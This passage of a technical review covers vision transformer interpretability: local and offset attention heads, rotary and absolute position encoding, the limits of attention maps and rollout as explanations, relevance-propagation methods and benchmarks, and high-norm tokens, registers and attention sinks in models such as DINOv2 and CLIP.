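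Training techniques, as well as data, can produce local heads. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small ViT on the 50,000-image CIFAR-100 training set with each of the eight combinations of three common training techniques. One of them, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. They measure attention distance as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, and uniform attention has a distance of about 0.42. The most local head in every model trained with CutMix had a distance of 0.024 or less, while the lowest distance in any model trained without it was 0.210.

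They suggest that CutMix rewards local processing because it forces the model to recognise objects from fragments. The most extreme head is closer to a 1×1 filter than to a 3×3 one. Its value was 0.008, and an adjacent patch is 0.101 away on this scale, so on average the head must have put at least 92% of its attention on the query patch itself.

The experiment also weakens the evidence linking locality to accuracy. Adding CutMix alone raised accuracy from 48.5% to 55.1%. A different augmentation method alone raised it to 55.2% without producing strongly local heads. The models had only 2.4 million parameters, and the researchers trained each one once. On two other datasets, the full set of techniques had a much weaker effect, lowering the minimum from 0.317 to 0.199 and from 0.301 to 0.244.

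Training can also change which layers attend most locally. *Growing to See* (2026) examined models trained with the method of DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2. Attention was most local around layer 11 in the standard model, but around layers 3 to 6 in models grown during training. The usual progression from local to global attention therefore depends on how a transformer is trained, whereas a CNN's receptive field can only widen from one convolution to the next.

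### Heads that look to one side

*Teaching Matters* (2022) examined the shape of local attention as well as its reach. The researchers took attention maps from 5,000 images, centred each one on the query patch, and averaged them. Some heads attended almost entirely to the query patch, some to a soft region around it, and some to a strip along its row or column. Offset heads attended to a spot to one side of the query patch, above it or below it. These offset heads most closely resemble the nine heads in Cordonnier and colleagues' proof.

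Offset heads appeared in every model the researchers examined, and *Teaching Matters* calls them absolutely necessary. It argues that a ViT has no built-in way to test whether neighboring features are in a particular arrangement. InceptionV1's car detector, for example, checks for windows above wheels directly through its filter. The presence of offset heads in differently trained models makes the claim plausible, but showing that a ViT needs them would take an intervention, such as preventing them from forming and seeing whether the model finds another solution.

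In a longer circuit proposed on this basis, offset heads first bring each patch information about its neighbours. A later "composition" head then gathers the results into one token, where an MLP might recognise, say, a grasshopper's head from a green diagonal beside a curved edge. The idea comes from language models, where one head adds information about the previous word to each word's representation and a later head uses that information.

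This is still a hypothesis, supported mainly by one ViT's attention patterns, which cluster around the query patch in early layers and spread out from about layer 8 or 9. Those patterns also fit many other explanations. It is also unclear why the second head is needed, since an offset head already copies its neighbour's features into the query token, and the MLP in the same layer could combine them. Disabling the suspected composition head could test whether the model loses combinations of neighbouring features while keeping the individual features.

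### How newer models encode position

Many recent ViTs, including DINOv3, no longer add position to the tokens at the start. They use rotary encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column. If a query $q$ is in row $r_q$ and a key $k$ in row $r_k$, one pair contributes

$$q^\top R\big(\theta(r_k-r_q)\big)\,k$$

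to the score, where $R$ is a rotation and $\theta$ sets its speed. The absolute rows cancel and only their difference remains, as in a convolution. The score still depends on the content of both patches, so rotary encoding does not make a head local. ALiBi, another method that *What DINO saw* (2026) describes, comes closer to a locality prior because it lowers the attention score as distance increases.

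Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, compared four ViTs that use absolute position embeddings with four that use rotary encoding. In the models with absolute embeddings, about 20 row and column features found by a sparse autoencoder hold most of the spatial structure. Shuffling these features among the patches lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than swapping them between images at the same positions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues lost only three points when they trained a ViT without position information. The tests differ, but the larger loss from shuffling makes sense because a model that never had this information learns to classify images without it.

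Setting the rotations to zero in the rotary models let the researchers remove position information exactly. When they removed the row rotations, a linear classifier could no longer identify a token's row but could still identify its column, and removing the column rotations had the reverse effect. Since rotations encode only offsets, the models can compute absolute position only relative to a reference point, and they use the edge of the image. By the fifth block, the classifiers identified the row or column of border patches with 95–100% accuracy, compared with 14–56% for interior patches.

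Every block applies the rotations again, so a rotary model can recover lost position. When Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six of 12 blocks, the later blocks rebuilt 50–71% of the spatial structure. In one ViT-Base, keeping the rotations off for head number 6 in all six later blocks reduced the recovery of rows by 5.2 points and of columns by only 0.1. These are six separate heads with the same number, so the result doesn't identify a single row-finding head, and the researchers could not explain what the heads compute.

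Where a researcher can edit position information depends on how the model encodes it. A single edit to the tokens early in the network works with absolute embeddings, but it may fail with rotary encoding because later heads add the information again.

### Checking a head

The width of a convolutional filter is set in the network's code, but researchers have to measure how far a ViT head attends by running it on example images. Averaging over those images can mislead. A head that attends to the left in some images and to the right in others would appear in the average to have a soft local pattern covering both sides, even though it has no such pattern in any single image. Researchers can detect this by comparing the average with the head's attention in single images.

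*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) found that lower-layer heads often keep the same pattern whatever the image, while patterns in higher layers tend to change with the content. A researcher can treat a head with a fixed pattern much like one cell of a convolutional filter and study its value and output matrices to see what it copies. In the first layer of a ViT with absolute position embeddings, the term $p_qMp_k^\top$ shows roughly which positions the head attends to most, using only the weights. The term gives the full picture only if the three terms involving content are small.

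A head whose attention pattern changes from image to image may still have a stable role. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found some heads that attended more to foreground objects and others that attended more to the background in every image analysed. Describing such a head by its offsets would be useless, because the object's position varies between images. Researchers have to find out which property of a patch attracts the head's attention, and several earlier layers may have computed that property.

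## Why attention maps are unreliable explanations

An attention map, usually taken from the [CLS] row of a head in the last layer, is the quickest way to see which patches that head attends to. Software arranges the 196 patch weights of ViT-Base in a grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it from dark to bright. The map leaves out most of the computation, although it looks like a picture of what the model based its decision on.

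### DINO's maps outline objects

In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), Caron, Touvron and colleagues drew these maps for the first DINO models. With 480-pixel images and 8-pixel patches, each map had 3,600 values instead of 196, and the bright areas followed the outlines of objects. Different heads picked out different objects or parts, including small or partly hidden ones, although the models were trained without labels or outlines.

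To measure how closely attention maps match objects, the researchers kept the patches that together held 60% of a map's attention and compared that region with the true object outlines in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The score is the area the two regions share divided by their combined area, counting the shared part once. For a small ViT with 16-pixel patches, the best DINO head scored 45.9%, the best head of a supervised ViT scored 27.3%, and a random baseline scored 22.0%.

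Object outlines that need no labelling are useful in themselves, and *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes how researchers turn DINO's maps into object masks. *Teaching Matters* found that MoCo, MAE and BEiT, which also train without labels, produced maps that matched objects about as well as DINO's. Maps from the late layers of supervised and CLIP models were much worse, though those from their early and middle layers came closer.

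None of this shows that the maps explain a classification. The supervised ViT reached 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.0% for a linear classifier trained on DINO's output, yet its maps outlined objects only a little better than chance. Either the ViT relied heavily on something other than the objects, or the attention maps from its last layer did not show what it relied on.

### What the map leaves out

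A head's result for the [CLS] token is

$$\sum_j a_j v_j ,$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value vector. The map shows only $a_j$.

*Token Transformation Matters* (2024) objects that attention-based explanations in general treat attention weights as contributions and ignore the tokens that the weights multiply. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on one patch and 0.4 on another, and their value vectors have lengths 1 and 10. The patches then contribute vectors of length 0.6 and 4, so the second contributes nearly seven times as much even though the first is brighter on the map.

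The vector's direction matters as well as its length. With the same attention weight of 0.4, the second patch is evidence for a dog if its vector, after multiplication by the head's output matrix, points in a direction that raises the score for "dog". The patch counts against a dog if the vector points the opposite way, and it has no direct effect on the score if the vector is at right angles to that direction.

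The map also leaves out the rest of the network. ViT-Base's final [CLS] token is the sum of 157 vectors, and a map of one last-layer head concerns only one of them. Averaging the maps of all 12 heads in that layer still leaves out the 132 heads in earlier layers, every MLP and the starting value. Information about a dog's ear may have reached [CLS] in layer 8, and the last layer would then not have to attend to the ear again.

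By the last layer, a patch token also contains information from other patches. Raghu and colleagues found that late tokens in a ViT still resemble their own part of the image most, but the token for a patch highlighted in an attention map may be contributing information from elsewhere in the image. In several modern ViTs, a few outlier tokens also dominate the maps. This is one reason why *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating attention maps as qualitative visualisations.

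Finally, an attention map does not depend on the class being explained. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the same map has to explain both the "dog" score and the "cat" score.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back through all the layers. They worked on language models, but the method carries over to ViTs unchanged. It averages the heads of each layer into one table $A_L$. To account for the residual stream, they add the identity matrix $I$, which stands for each token keeping its own content, and halve the sum so that each row still adds up to one:

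$$R_L=\tfrac12\,(A_L+I)\,R_{L-1},\qquad R_0=I .$$

The [CLS] row of the final table is the explanation, and it gives each patch a score. Suppose [CLS] puts 0.4 of its attention on patch B in the second layer, and B puts 0.5 of its attention on patch C in the first. After halving, these become 0.2 and 0.25, so this path adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to C's score. Multiplying the tables sums the contributions of all such paths.

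Rollout covers every layer, but it assumes that tokens mix linearly, in proportion to their attention weights. It ignores the value vectors, so it gets the example with lengths 1 and 10 wrong, just as a plain attention map does. It also ignores the MLPs and the differences between heads. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adds that rollout cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel can add up to a high score.

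The factor of one half is another weak point because it implies that each attention step replaces half of a token's content. Raghu and colleagues found that the [CLS] token stays almost unchanged through the first half of a ViT, but in rollout the path on which [CLS] keeps its content has a weight of only 1/64 after six layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses rollout to describe how attention could spread information, not as an exact account of how the tokens change.

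Rollout can still improve greatly on raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer language model to predict whether a sentence's next verb would be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared that ranking with the rankings from raw attention and rollout. For the last layer, the rank correlations were 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of reviews, they ranked words by gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. They advised caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

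### Relevance propagation

Chefer and colleagues start from the score for one class and work backwards. Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 6 and 2. For inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_{ji}$, the basic rule is

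$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{x_jw_{ji}}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}w_{j'i}}\,R_i ,$$

and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Transformers cause trouble for this rule. Where a skip connection adds 100 and −99 to get 1, the two branches receive relevances of 100 and −99. The total is right, but the individual numbers are useless, and they grow as the calculation continues. Chefer and colleagues rescale them so that neither branch's total exceeds the relevance coming in. They then combine the layers as rollout does, but replace the attention table of layer $b$ with

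$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\big)^+ .$$

Here $\nabla A$ measures how much the class score would change if each attention weight changed slightly, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. A patch that receives heavy attention but doesn't affect the class score therefore drops out of the map, and the maps for "dog" and "cat" can differ.

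*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, AttnLRP, which also carries relevance through the computation inside the attention head. Where attention weights multiply value vectors, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the weights and half to the values. It then approximates the softmax as linear around its current value to pass the weights' half on to the queries and keys. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers left out the MLPs.

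These methods account for much more of the network than rollout does, but they rely on conventions for dividing credit. If a head multiplies an attention weight of 0.4 by a value of 10 to contribute 4, nothing in the network determines how much of the 4 to credit to the weight and how much to the value, because setting either to zero would remove all of it. A different rule for dividing the credit would give a different map of the same computation.

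### The dispute over attention as explanation

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) summarises an earlier debate in language processing about whether attention counts as explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights are not faithful, because shuffling them often leaves the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) stressed plausibility, meaning how well an explanation matches human intuition. On this view, an explanation that is not strictly faithful may still be useful to its reader. Bibal and colleagues later took a middle position, that attention can be an explanation of a model's behaviour without being the only one.

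Similar value vectors could explain Jain and Wallace's result. If every token has the same value vector $v$, then $\sum_j a_jv=v$ for any weights that add up to one, so shuffling the weights doesn't change the head's output. Abnar and Zuidema suspected that tokens in the higher layers of their language model all carry much the same information. A sharply peaked map can therefore come from a head whose output would be about the same whichever token it attended to.

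In mechanistic interpretability, an attention map's faithfulness to the model's computation must take priority over its plausibility. A plausible but unfaithful map is worse than an obviously bad one because readers are less likely to check it.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether explanation methods that work on CNNs also work on transformers. They ran 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight pretrained networks: the CNN ResNet-50, the standard ViT-B/16, and six newer designs that change how attention works or mix it with convolution.

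Grad-CAM is the usual explanation method for CNNs. It takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds them up and keeps the positive part. For ViT-B/16, the patch tokens were arranged in a grid and used in place of the feature maps. Grad-CAM++, a variant, weights each position separately using higher-order derivatives.

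The first test, the pointing game, counts how often the map's brightest pixel falls inside a rectangle drawn around the object. The objects are large and usually central, so a random pixel would land inside the rectangle about 61% of the time. A stricter test measures how much of the map's total brightness falls inside the object's exact outline, where a random map would score 0.18. A third test, sensitivity, measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, and lower values are better.

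| Method | Pointing game: ResNet-50 | Pointing game: ViT-B/16 | Exact outline: ResNet-50 | Exact outline: ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity: ResNet-50 | Sensitivity: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 17.18 |
| VarGrad (variance of gradients under noise) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 16.41 |
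| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – | – | 0.93 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – | – | 0.09 |

Rollout scored 0.64 in the pointing game, barely above the random baseline, yet it was the most stable of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16. Its maps were nearly flat, and a map that hardly depends on the image will be stable.

Grad-CAM++ scored 0.97 on ResNet-50 but only 0.49 on ViT-B/16, below the random floor. Nishankar and colleagues trace this to a division in its formula. Grad-CAM++ assumes that the class score is a weighted sum over positions in the feature maps, which holds for ResNet-50. In a ViT, the score comes from a [CLS] token that mixes all the patches through a softmax. The terms in the denominator can then nearly cancel, which makes the weights huge and meaningless. Plain Grad-CAM avoids the problem because it averages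 ordinary gradients.

The explanation fits the other networks. On Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, the two versions of Grad-CAM were about equally stable. But the average of 17.18 exaggerates the typical failure. When the researchers reran the test on 100 images, the median sensitivity of Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but one image reached 523. Plain Grad-CAM averaged 0.27 in the same rerun instead of 1.94, so part of its apparent instability on the ViT depends on the implementation.

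Rankings of the methods were only weakly similar across networks. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses simplified attention without the softmax. There is therefore little reason to expect the best method for a CNN to be the best for a transformer.

The pointing game also made most methods look better than they did when tested against the exact outlines. Grad-CAM had a perfect score on Swin in the pointing game but scored 0.51 on the stricter test, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. The stricter test covered only six gradient-based methods, so there are no figures for rollout or AttnLRP.

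The benchmark can't separate the effect of architecture from that of capacity, as Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not match the models' sizes, which range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. It also includes only one CNN and one standard ViT. The failure of Grad-CAM++ is still convincing, because the mechanism behind the failure predicts which networks it should affect, but the correlation of 0.35 could partly reflect differences in size.

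Both localisation tests also have the weakness already seen with DINO, since they reward maps that match the object. If a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them, an accurate map will highlight the water and score badly. The benchmark also measured faithfulness, as the correlation between how bright a patch of the map is and how much changing those pixels affects the network's output. Every method scored close to zero on this measure, so the researchers could not tell the methods apart.

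### Faithfulness depends on how patches are removed

The standard way to test a map's faithfulness is to delete the pixels it marks as most important and see how fast the class score falls. The result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) applied the test to maps of defects on semiconductor wafers. They scored each method by the area under the falling curve, where lower is better. When they set deleted pixels to zero, a small ViT with rollout scored 0.211, while two CNNs and a Swin, all with Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed.

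RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the effect on the score, without needing access to attention or gradients. It did better than rollout and Grad-CAM in the zero-fill test, at about 0.1 for every network. Reading a transformer's attention weights therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful map than treating the model as a black box.

Setting pixels to zero or blurring them creates unnatural images, and the score may fall for that reason alone. A ViT allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can block a patch inside the attention computation so that no other token can attend to it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) used this method on a model that classifies breast MRI scans. Deleting patches in random order gave an area of 0.512, while ordering them by last-layer attention gave 0.407, and by rollout 0.413. Both were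 therefore informative, but rollout, which traces attention through all the layers, was no improvement over last-layer attention.

Grad-CAM did better, at 0.336. But when Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all the classes to remove class-specific information, its score worsened to 0.475, behind both attention methods. Much of its advantage therefore came from this information. The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and the ranking may differ for a more accurate model.

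### Correcting the maps

Some researchers think attention is worth keeping if they can filter out the noise. Ayyar and colleagues multiply the attention matrices through the layers separately for each head, instead of averaging the heads first. For each head, they keep only the entries at least $K$ standard deviations above the mean. They then add up the results across heads, giving more weight to heads with stronger peaks. A second version first multiplies attention by its gradient, which makes the map specific to a class.

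The maps were tested on 5,000 ImageNet images by deleting patches from most to least important, then in the reverse order. The score is the difference between the two effects, and higher is better. The filtered maps scored 8.05 and the class-specific ones 8.33, compared with less than 8 for ordinary rollout, 8.69 for AttnLRP and 0.02 for a random map. Filtering helps a little, but the gains are smaller than the variation between images. The filtered maps also agreed better with where people looked in photographs of Mexican buildings, but this is evidence only that the maps are plausible.

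Multiplying attention maps across layers separately for each head also has a problem. All heads read from the same residual stream, so head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next. The paths this method follows therefore depend partly on how the heads happen to be numbered.

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, make a more fundamental correction. Their method, BiCAM, published in March 2026, gives patch $j$ the score

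$$m_j=\sum_{\ell}\sum_h \alpha^{(\ell)}_{h,j}\,\big(v^{(\ell)}_{h,j}\cdot g^{(\ell)}_h\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $v$ the value vector, and $g$ the gradient of the class score with respect to what head $h$ passes to [CLS] in layer $\ell$. The sum runs over the last eight of ViT-Base's 12 layers. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, if $g$ has length 1 and points the same way as the longer value vector, the second patch scores 4 and the first at most 0.6. If $g$ points the opposite way, the second patch scores −4.

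BiCAM keeps the negative scores. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, it marks the elephant as evidence for the class "tusker" and the zebra as evidence against it. For the class "zebra", it reverses the two. Su and Luo measured faithfulness by removing patches in both orders and subtracting one area from the other, so a higher score is better.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC, images with two classes |
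|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| LRP-based method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| AG-CAM (attention weighted by gradients) | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 |

Rollout falls furthest behind on images with two classes, as expected, because it cannot tell the classes apart. BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM is small, and Su and Luo replaced removed patches with zeros, which can change rankings. They also softened the attention weights before using them, so $\alpha$ is not quite what the model computed. They chose the amount of softening and the number of layers that gave the best overlap with objects on VOC. Stronger softening, or using all 12 layers, gave higher faithfulness there, but they favoured overlap even though BiCAM was designed to be faithful.

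### What an attention map can be used for

An attention map records exactly where one head drew information from in one image. This makes it good evidence about routing, and it can be used, for example, to identify offset heads, which always attend to a neighbouring patch. To find out what the head did with the information, a researcher also has to examine the value vectors and the output matrix. To find out whether it mattered, they have to measure the effect on the class score. DINO's maps are also an easy way to outline objects, and for that purpose they can be judged by whether the outlines are right.

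An attention map is at best a hypothesis about why a model classified an image as it did, and the hypothesis has to be tested. If the map for a picture of a boat highlights the water, a researcher can block the water patches from attention and run the model again. If the score for "boat" hardly changes, the classification did not depend on the water, even though the map highlighted it.

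## High-norm tokens and what they hold

DINO's attention maps outline objects cleanly, but those of its successor, DINOv2, also contain a few bright spots in empty parts of the background. LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels, worked well with DINO but no better with DINOv2 than with supervised models. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the spots to high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens whose vectors are far longer than those of other patches in the same model.

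### Where and when they appear

The norm of a token with entries $z_1,\dots,z_d$ is its length,

$$\lVert z\rVert=\sqrt{z_1^2+\dots+z_d^2}.$$

In DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens have a norm between 0 and 100 after the last layer, but a small, separate group has norms roughly ten times higher. Darcet and colleagues picked a cutoff of 150 by hand, which put 2.37% of the tokens in the high-norm group, or about six in an image of 256 patches. The original DINO has no such group.

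The high-norm tokens separate from the others around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Of the six sizes of DINOv2 examined, the three largest (ViT-L and up) had them.

To see which patches become high-norm tokens, the researchers compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before attention had mixed information between patches. The patches that later acquired high norms were very similar to their neighbours, as patches of plain sky are. They also tended to lie near the image border, where photographs usually show background.

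The location of high-norm tokens depends on more than image content. In the official DINOv2 model, their locations form vertical stripes. Darcet and colleagues attribute the stripes to the training code, which shrank the grid of position embeddings without smoothing it first. The stripes disappeared when they added the smoothing.

A patch's surroundings matter too. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) gave CLIP models two crops of the same image, one patch apart, and looked only at the patches both crops contain. These patches have identical pixels in both crops, but their positions and some of the surrounding patches differ. The high-norm tokens often moved to other patches. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the [CLS] token's attention to high-norm tokens moved by 4.4 patches on average between the two crops, compared with 1.3 for its attention to the other patches. A single convolution would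 respond to the shared patches the same way in both crops, except near the borders.

### What linear probes recover

Darcet and colleagues then tested what the tokens contain with linear probes, simple models trained to predict something from a single token while the ViT stays fixed. A probe for the patch's position was right for 41.7% of normal tokens, with an average error of 0.79, and for 22.8% of high-norm tokens, with an average error of 5.09. The position embedding adds this information to every token at the start, so later layers must have cancelled some of it or obscured it with other information.

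A second probe reconstructed each patch's pixels from its token. Its error was 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm ones, even though the plain patches where high-norm tokens appear should, if anything, be easier to reconstruct.

The third probe had to classify the whole image from a single token, chosen at random from either the normal or the high-norm group. The results were as follows, with the [CLS] token for comparison:

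| Token | ImageNet | Aircraft models | Car models | Bird species | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patch | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% | 18.6% | 97.1% |
| High-norm patch | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 99.3% |
| [CLS] | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% | 91.3% | 99.4% |

The aircraft result is the most quoted and among the most extreme. On ImageNet the difference is only 3.2 points. Still, a high-norm token usually sits on background, and a patch of sky does not show which model of aircraft is in the image, so most of the information about the aircraft must have reached the token through attention.

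Darcet and colleagues inferred from these results that large, sufficiently trained ViTs learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. This would lose little information, because the neighbouring patches look much the same. They also found no high-norm tokens in masked autoencoders (MAE), ViTs trained only to fill in hidden patches, with no training objective for the image as a whole. But DINO has such an objective and also lacks high-norm tokens, and the researchers say they could not fully determine what in the training produces them.

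The probes show only that the image's class can be decoded from a high-norm token. Testing whether the ViT uses the class information in that token requires an intervention.

### The 2026 reproduction

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the tests on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (March 2026). They first distinguished attention artifacts from high-norm tokens, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as the same thing. An artifact is a patch that receives anomalously heavy attention, and it need not have a high norm. In DINOv2-g, maps of attention and token norms look nearly identical, but in DINOv2-L, [CLS] attends heavily to several patches whose final norms are ordinary, and there are very few true high-norm tokens. Researchers therefore can't identify high-norm tokens from attention maps alone.

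The reproduction also found high-norm tokens in small models, and OpenCLIP-B has higher norms than the much larger OpenCLIP-H. These findings contradict the simple rule that size causes the phenomenon. Darcet and colleagues had already noticed outliers in the base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, and their size threshold came only from DINOv2.

The probe results for six models are below. In each cell, the first number is for normal tokens and the second for high-norm ones. DeiT3-M is a medium-sized DeiT-III, and Swin-S and PVT-b2 are transformers with some locality built in.

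| Model | Position correct | Average position error | Pixel error | Image class correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.5% / 7.6% | 0.67 / 7.41 | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 3.87 / 6.38 | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 4.29 / 3.88 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% / 19.2% | 1.07 / 1.27 | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 2.67 / 2.59 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
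| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 1.21 / 0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

For DINOv2-g, the reproduction confirms the original findings and shows larger differences in position and ImageNet accuracy than the original did. For OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, it confirms that high-norm tokens are better for classification and worse for reconstructing pixels.

The position results for the smaller models are mixed, although the paper's summary reports that high-norm tokens do worse there too. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe predicts the exact position slightly more often from high-norm tokens, but its average error is much larger. That error is 6.38 patches, whereas always guessing the centre would give 5.35 if the tokens were spread evenly. This could happen if high-norm tokens occur more often at certain positions, because a probe that learned to guess those positions would sometimes be exactly right and otherwise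 far off. In DeiT3-M, exact accuracy is nearly equal, and the average error is smaller for high-norm tokens. The loss of pixel detail replicates in all the plain ViTs tested, but the evidence for a loss of position information is convincing mainly in DINOv2-g.

The definition of a high-norm token also changed. Baxevanakis and colleagues took the top 2% of tokens by norm in every model, whether or not those tokens formed a separate group. They do not form one in DINOv2-S, which makes it a useful control. Its high-norm tokens are only 1.4 points better for classification, but they too are worse for recovering position and pixel values. Some loss of local detail therefore accompanies a higher norm even in a model without real outliers, though the loss of position information is far greater in DINOv2-g.

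### Attention sinks and massive activations

Transformer language models have a similar oddity in that many heads put much of their attention on the first word or a punctuation mark, whatever the text is about. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and a sink can serve as the default.

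Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the sinks tend to be tokens with a few enormous entries, which they call massive activations. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry is around 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. They also found massive activations in the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2, but none in the MAE model. Where they appear, they are always in the same few entries of the vector, but on different patches from image to image.

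In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain why massive activations and sinks occur together in language models. Before each attention step, normalisation divides a token by a number proportional to its length. If one entry is 2,000 and the others are around 0.2, the large entry makes up nearly all of the length, so the division leaves the others close to zero. All such tokens are then almost the same, so the next head computes nearly identical keys for them and can learn to attend to those keys by default.

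A design change can also separate large activations from attention sinks. When the researchers added a second normalisation step to a 7-billion-parameter language model, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but sinks remained almost as common (44.7% on their measure, down from 46.0%). DINOv2-L has heavily attended patches of ordinary norm, which suggests that sinks can occur without large activations in ViTs too.

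### Stored information or a constant

Sun, Chen and colleagues went beyond probing and changed the activations directly. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four massive activations to zero cut average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while replacing them with their average values over many texts left it at 68.94%. In CLIP ViT-L, setting the two largest activations to zero significantly reduced ImageNet accuracy, while replacing them with their averages hardly changed it. These values must be large for the model to work well, but they don't have to vary with the image. The researchers conclude that massive activations work as fixed biases, constants that attention can add to its output.

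This result may be compatible with Darcet and colleagues' finding, despite the apparent contradiction, because the experiment on CLIP changed only two of a token's 1,024 entries. The other 1,022 could still encode the image's class, which a linear probe would then find.

A stronger test used DINOv2 models with registers, extra input tokens that take over the role of high-norm patches. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register with its average at every layer, which removes everything specific to the image from the registers. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in four model sizes, so ImageNet classification does not depend on image-specific information in the registers. The registers do hold such information. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) used them to predict an image's average colour better than from its averaged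 patches alone.

Ro and colleagues reached a similar result for CLIP's patch tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify features whose locations change between shifted crops, and found that these features are much more active on high-norm tokens than on others. Removing the features raised a linear classifier's accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points in all three CLIP models, so whatever class information they carried was also available elsewhere.

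Some evidence also counts against the constant-bias account. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, with an extra learned key and value in each head, which gave it an explicit constant to attend to. Its massive activations disappeared. *DINOv3* (2025) reports trying the same change in a ViT with 7 billion parameters, but some high-norm patches in the background persisted. If those patches served only to provide a constant, the change should have removed them all. However, the trial was a shortened training run, and the two models differ in many other ways.

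The two accounts are compatible if a high-norm token holds a large constant component and a smaller image-specific one. In DINOv2-g, where a high-norm token has about ten times the norm of its neighbours, normalisation would shrink the image-specific component to about a tenth of its usual size, but later heads could still read it. So far there is good evidence that ViTs store global information in these tokens, but only weak evidence that they depend on retrieving it.

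### Transformers with built-in locality, and CNNs

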